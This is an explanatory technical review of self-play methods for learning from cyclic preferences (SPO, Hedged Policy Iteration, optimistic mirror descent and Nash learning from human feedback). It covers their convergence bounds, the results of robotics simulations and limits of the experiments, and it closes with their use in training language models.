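In theory, SPO runs a separate copy of Hedge for every history the agent could reach. For runs of H steps, |A| possible actions and T rounds, the average of its policies is an approximate minimax winner, with an error of at most

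8H√(log|A| / T)

This error adds up the gains available to both players, so the optimality gap is at most half as large. With runs of 10 steps and three actions, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 176,000 rounds. Doubling the length of the runs or halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds needed. Progress is faster if one policy beats all the others by at least some margin Δ and none of the others beats another by more than Δ. The gap after T rounds then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so an agent loses little by using SPO when there is no cycle among the best policies.

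The practical version replaces the table of histories with a neural network and repeats four steps:

1. The agent completes a run.
2. The judge, usually a computer program, compares the run with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.
3. The average margin becomes the reward for the run, divided equally among its steps.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest in the queue.

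Dividing the reward equally does not change which policies are best, because the total for each run stays the same. But a good step and a bad step in the same run get the same reward, so the agent needs many runs to tell them apart.

### SPO on cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO on three options with cyclic preferences, for which they could calculate the minimax winner exactly. They varied the strengths of the three preferences and trained for 50 million steps each time. SPO's average choice was almost exactly the minimax winner. The baseline, an agent that kept refitting a reward model to its latest behaviour, typically settled on a single option.

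To help the baseline, the researchers gave it a stronger bonus for random behaviour, because with a weaker one it settled on an arbitrary option too early. They also tried refitting its reward model more often, but this made training unstable. The test therefore supports the proof that reward-based training can miss the minimax winner, and frequent refitting did not fix the problem in practice.

The next test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat plane. The preference between runs depended on where the robot ended up. A run lost to runs that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, as seen from the starting point, and runs that ended further out were better, up to a distance of 10. Nobody could calculate the minimax winner for this task, but by symmetry it should spread the final positions evenly over all directions. Over tens of millions of steps, the robot's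 final position swept around a circle with a radius of about 10 for all ten random seeds.

This matches the behaviour of Hedge on the gaits, where the current policy keeps moving while the average covers the whole circle. However, the one-player proof requires an exactly symmetric game, and this game is not exactly symmetric. In the published code, two runs that both end beyond the distance of 10 each get full marks for distance, whichever comes first in the comparison.

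Both tests measure the average over training, but the practical algorithm returns the single policy that does "best" on validation data. When preferences cycle, there may be no such policy. In the example with three gaits, the judge prefers round 24's lottery to round 9's by 0.03, round 38's to round 24's by 0.05, and round 9's to round 38's by 0.05, so whichever of these policies the developer saves, the judge prefers another.

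The theoretical version avoids this by returning a mixture of the robot's past policies. At the start of each run, the robot picks one at random and follows it to the end. A developer could imitate this by saving about a hundred policies at regular intervals, though this would take more storage.

### SPO without cycles

Swamy and colleagues ran most of their other tests on simulated control tasks with a hidden reward, where a program labelled the run with more reward as preferred. These conditions favour a reward model, yet SPO matched or beat the baseline while making about 1 million comparisons to the baseline's 2.5 million.

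When the researchers reversed some of the preferences at random, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy preferences, whereas SPO uses each one directly.

SPO did better than the baseline on a task in which the agent had to earn as much reward as possible overall but no more than a fixed amount in the last quarter of the run. An agent that earned reward at an even pace could collect at most four times the fixed amount. SPO consistently exceeded this total by earning faster early on, which the baseline struggled to do. The baseline's reward model scored each moment without information about what had come before, so it could not directly represent a limit on one part of the run.

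A million comparisons is far more than people can make. Christiano and colleagues, who trained robots on real human judgements, used fewer than a thousand per task. In most applications, SPO would therefore need to replace the judge with a preference model, a network that predicts human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues describe this arrangement but do not test it.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

HPI, an algorithm by Colaço Carr and colleagues, applies self-play to the Markov decision contest, where the judge compares single moments instead of whole runs. Each round has three steps.

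The algorithm first computes the current policy's occupancy measure xₖ, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair, and adds it to a running average.

It then scores every state-action pair by its average margin against the current policy's own moments:

c(s, a) = Σ xₖ(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′))

An action can also affect later scores, so the algorithm calculates Q(s, a), the expected sum of all the scores that follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its current policy.

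Finally, it multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales. This is a Hedge update in every state at once. With one state and the three gaits as actions, Q is the margin of each gait against the current lottery, and HPI reproduces the rounds in the table above.

After the last round, HPI returns a single policy with the average occupancy measure. In each state, this policy chooses actions in proportion to the average share of time spent taking them there. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a state and always turns left there, while another spends 10% of its time in the state and always turns right. On average, the two spend 45% of their time turning left in this state and 5% turning right, so the returned policy turns left there 90% of the time. Averaging their action probabilities would instead give 50%.

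After K rounds, with a suitable learning rate, the optimality gap of the returned policy is at most

4 M_max τ √(log|A| / K)

where M_max is the largest margin and τ measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run shares of time. The guarantee requires the unichain condition and also that no policy makes the agent pass through states in a fixed rhythm, such as alternating forever between two of them.

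If margins are at most 1, this formula is the same as the bound on SPO's gap with τ in place of H. For a robot that settles quickly but runs for thousands of steps, τ could be far smaller than H. With three actions and runs of 2,048 steps, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 7 billion rounds for SPO and about 176,000 for HPI with τ = 10. These are worst-case guarantees for different problems, since SPO's margins compare whole runs, and neither covers neural networks. They therefore don't show how much faster HPI is in practice.

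### Cloning the average policy

For large problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the exact occupancy measure with samples of the agent's behaviour and use a neural network for the policy. They tested two versions, HPI and HPI-Clip. HPI penalises large changes to the policy. HPI-Clip ignores any further gain from an action once its probability has changed by more than 20% in a round. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, limits updates in the same way. HPI-Clip's update is identical to PPO's if the margins are differences in a scalar reward.

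Because a network cannot store an average over hundreds of earlier versions of itself, the researchers saved one trajectory per round, about 490 in all, and trained the final network to imitate them. With exact calculations, this cloning step recovers the average, because a policy that best predicts the saved actions has the average occupancy measure.

The clone can only approximate the mix of earlier policies, because its network draws each action from a single bell curve. If half of the earlier policies pushed hard left in some state and the other half pushed hard right, the clone would centre its bell curve on not pushing. Its average action would be right, but it might rarely take either action it was meant to imitate.

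Cloning also works only if the judge compares moments, because a clone without memory may mix the gaits within every run.

### Thirteen simulated tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared both versions with SPO on 13 simulated robotics tasks. They call SPO "SPPO", a name also used for another self-play method, for language models. The default length of a run was 2,048 steps. Each algorithm trained for one million steps on each task, with ten random seeds. They measured learning efficiency by the area under the learning curve, which is large when an agent performs well early and continues to do so. They counted a difference as clear only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

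Eleven of the tasks came from a standard collection with ordinary rewards, and the margin between two moments was the difference in reward. The other two had cyclic preferences:

- Reacher-NT uses a jointed arm. The judge prefers a fingertip further from the centre and an arm further counter-clockwise, so the ideal is to sweep the fingertip around a full circle.
- Walker2d-NT uses the two-legged walker whose moments count as "high", "fast" or "stable" by their highest score. Each label beats one of the others by the same margin, so the ideal is to spend a third of the time on each.

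| Tasks | Version | Clearly better than SPO | Clearly worse than SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ordinary tasks | HPI-Clip | 7 | 1 |
| 11 ordinary tasks | HPI | 6 | 1 |
| 2 cyclic tasks | HPI-Clip | 2 | 0 |
| 2 cyclic tasks | HPI | 2 | 0 |

The cyclic tasks have no reward to plot, so the researchers estimated the optimality gap. Every 200,000 steps, they sampled 100 trajectories from the policy and trained a new agent with PPO to beat them. They used the new agent's margin of victory as the estimate.

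An imperfect opponent achieves a smaller margin than the best possible opponent would, so the estimates may be too low, and by different amounts for different algorithms. The researchers chose the arm over Ant because the estimates were more reliable for it, and they checked the results against the behaviour. As the estimated gap shrank, the arm's fingertip traced a larger circle and the walker divided its time more evenly among the three labels. A weak opponent is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

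### Where HPI's advantage came from

In the main tests, every algorithm had access to exact margins between moments, but SPO averaged the scores over the whole run and gave each step the same reward. Its designers meant it for judges who compare complete runs. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the effect of this averaging by applying it to shorter and shorter stretches. Performance improved in most tasks, and with stretches of a single step, SPO behaved like HPI-Clip.

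The results on the 11 ordinary tasks therefore provide little evidence about how well HPI handles cycles. HPI-Clip's update is the same as PPO's on these tasks, so its wins over SPO mostly show that an agent learns faster when it knows which moments were good. A developer whose judges can compare only whole runs would not have this information and could not apply HPI directly.

On the two cyclic tasks, HPI's advantage may also come from cloning. Both versions of HPI had the cloning step and SPO did not, so the comparison was between an approximate average and a policy that keeps changing under Hedge-like updates. The researchers also chose the cloning settings by testing them on Reacher-NT, one of the two cyclic tasks. A comparison with a version of SPO that cloned its average behaviour would have been more informative, because it would have separated the effect of averaging from that of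 step-by-step scores.

SPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers rebuilt it on PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues had used Soft Actor-Critic for continuous control. Using PPO throughout makes the comparison fairer, but the result may not apply to the original version. The researchers did tune SPO's learning rate for the new setting.

On easy tasks such as balancing a pole, every self-play algorithm, which compared the agent with its own past policies, eventually collapsed. Once the recent policies were all nearly perfect, the agent could rarely beat them, so its reward no longer reflected its good performance. Adding 100 samples from the first policy to the comparisons solved the problem.

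### Learned preference models

In another set of tests, Colaço Carr and colleagues replaced the exact margins with learned ones. For each task and algorithm, they saved 500 trajectories from an earlier training run, drew 100,000 comparisons from them, fitted three preference models and trained the agent again on the models' predictions. HPI-Clip was again clearly better than SPO on 7 of the 11 ordinary tasks and clearly worse on 1. HPI was better on 8 and worse on 1. Both were better than SPO on the two cyclic tasks.

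So the advantage remained despite errors in the preference model. But the conditions were easier than those a developer would usually face. The saved trajectories came from an earlier training run that used the exact margins, so they already included the behaviour of a trained agent. Each algorithm also learned from its own earlier trajectories, so one that did well the first time could have had better data the second time. And a formula generated the comparisons, more than a hundred times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected from people for a task.

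In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the cycles into the preferences. The results show that self-play can learn an approximately unbeaten mixture when the preferences contain a known cycle. The experiments did not test whether people would like a robot that learned their own preferences in this way.

### Policies that settle

Averaging or cloning would be unnecessary if the final policy itself approached the minimax winner, a property called last-iterate convergence. Swamy and colleagues point out that SPO gains this property if optimistic mirror descent replaces Hedge. The change is small. The update counts the latest margin twice and subtracts the one before:

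pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) × e^(η(2M(x, pₜ) − M(x, pₜ₋₁)))

The extra term accounts for the next change in advance. If B's margin is rising, the update already includes part of the next rise, and this is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one. For the three gaits with η = 1, the distance to the 30/50/20 lottery shrinks by about 1.6% per round once that distance is small. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026) build on optimistic mirror descent in a method for aligning language models over several steps.

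Another approach adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With a penalty of strength λ, each round also pulls the lottery back towards the reference:

pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x)^(1−ηλ) × reference(x)^(ηλ) × e^(ηM(x, pₜ))

If the pull is strong enough to cancel the outward drift, the lottery settles where

p(x) ∝ reference(x) × e^(M(x, p)/λ)

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. According to Swamy and colleagues, Munos and colleagues aim for a quantal response equilibrium, in which better options are more likely but worse ones keep some probability, because this lets them prove that the final policy converges. They tested the method on summarising documents.

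The penalty changes the target, however. For the three gaits, the lottery settles at different points depending on λ and the reference:

| λ | Reference (A, B, C) | Final lottery (A, B, C) | Best gait's margin over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | equal shares | 31%, 50%, 20% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | equal shares | 38%, 43%, 19% | 0.020 |
| 1 | equal shares | 36%, 33%, 31% | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 57%, 40%, 3% | 0.106 |

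With a weak penalty of 0.1 and an even reference, the result is close to the minimax winner. With a reference that mostly uses A, the same penalty leaves a policy that B beats by more than 0.1. Developers of language models often want the penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, because that model already writes well and the preference model may be wrong about unusual text. But the resulting policy is a compromise between the two models, and the preference model may prefer another policy to it.

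A weak penalty also requires a smaller learning rate. With a learning rate of η = 1 and an even reference, a penalty of 0.1 brings the lottery about 8% closer to its target each round. A penalty of 0.01 cancels the drift only if the learning rate is below about 0.66.

One way to remove the bias is to let the lottery converge, use the result as the new reference, and repeat. Starting from equal shares with λ = 0.1, the lottery over gaits first converges to 38/43/19, then to 33/50/17, 29/52/19 and 29/51/20, approaching the minimax winner's 30/50/20. Magnetic Preference Optimization, a 2025 method for language models, is also designed for last-iterate convergence.

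The gait figures all assume that the agent knows each gait's exact average margin. An agent that sees only individual comparison results has to estimate the margins, and noise in those results can keep its policy from converging. Swamy and colleagues mention an algorithm whose final policy converges despite the noise, but more slowly, and they list the problem among the open questions.

### Self-play for language models

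With a language model, every prompt is a separate game, since it makes no sense to compare answers to different prompts. SPO's queue of past trajectories is therefore no use, and the model has to generate at least two answers to each prompt for the judge to compare. Self-play thus needs more computation than training on a scalar reward, which can score a single answer.

Several methods approximate the Hedge update for this setting. In one of them, by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, the model writes two answers to a prompt and then adjusts its own probabilities until

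(change in log-probability of answer 1 − change in log-probability of answer 2) / η

is as close as possible to the difference in their rewards. If it matched the difference exactly for every pair of answers, the result would be the Hedge update. For self-play, the reward of an answer is its average margin against the model's other answers. Gao and colleagues say that their method can handle intransitive preferences in this way, but their experiments focus on learned scalar rewards, so the chat benchmarks on which it did well are not evidence about cycles. Other researchers repeat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers.

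Colaço Carr and colleagues write that methods based on pairwise preferences consistently outperform those that maximise a scalar reward in short interactions, such as single answers. This advantage may not come from cycles, because self-play always trains on the model's current answers, whereas plain DPO learns from a fixed set of older ones. Swamy and colleagues show that, even with transitive preferences, a model trained on a fixed set may start a sentence in a way the data never covered, and then have no examples from which to learn how to finish it. To find out how much cycles matter, researchers would have to compare self-play with a scalar reward refitted just as often on the same fresh answers, using prompts where the judge's preferences are known to cycle.
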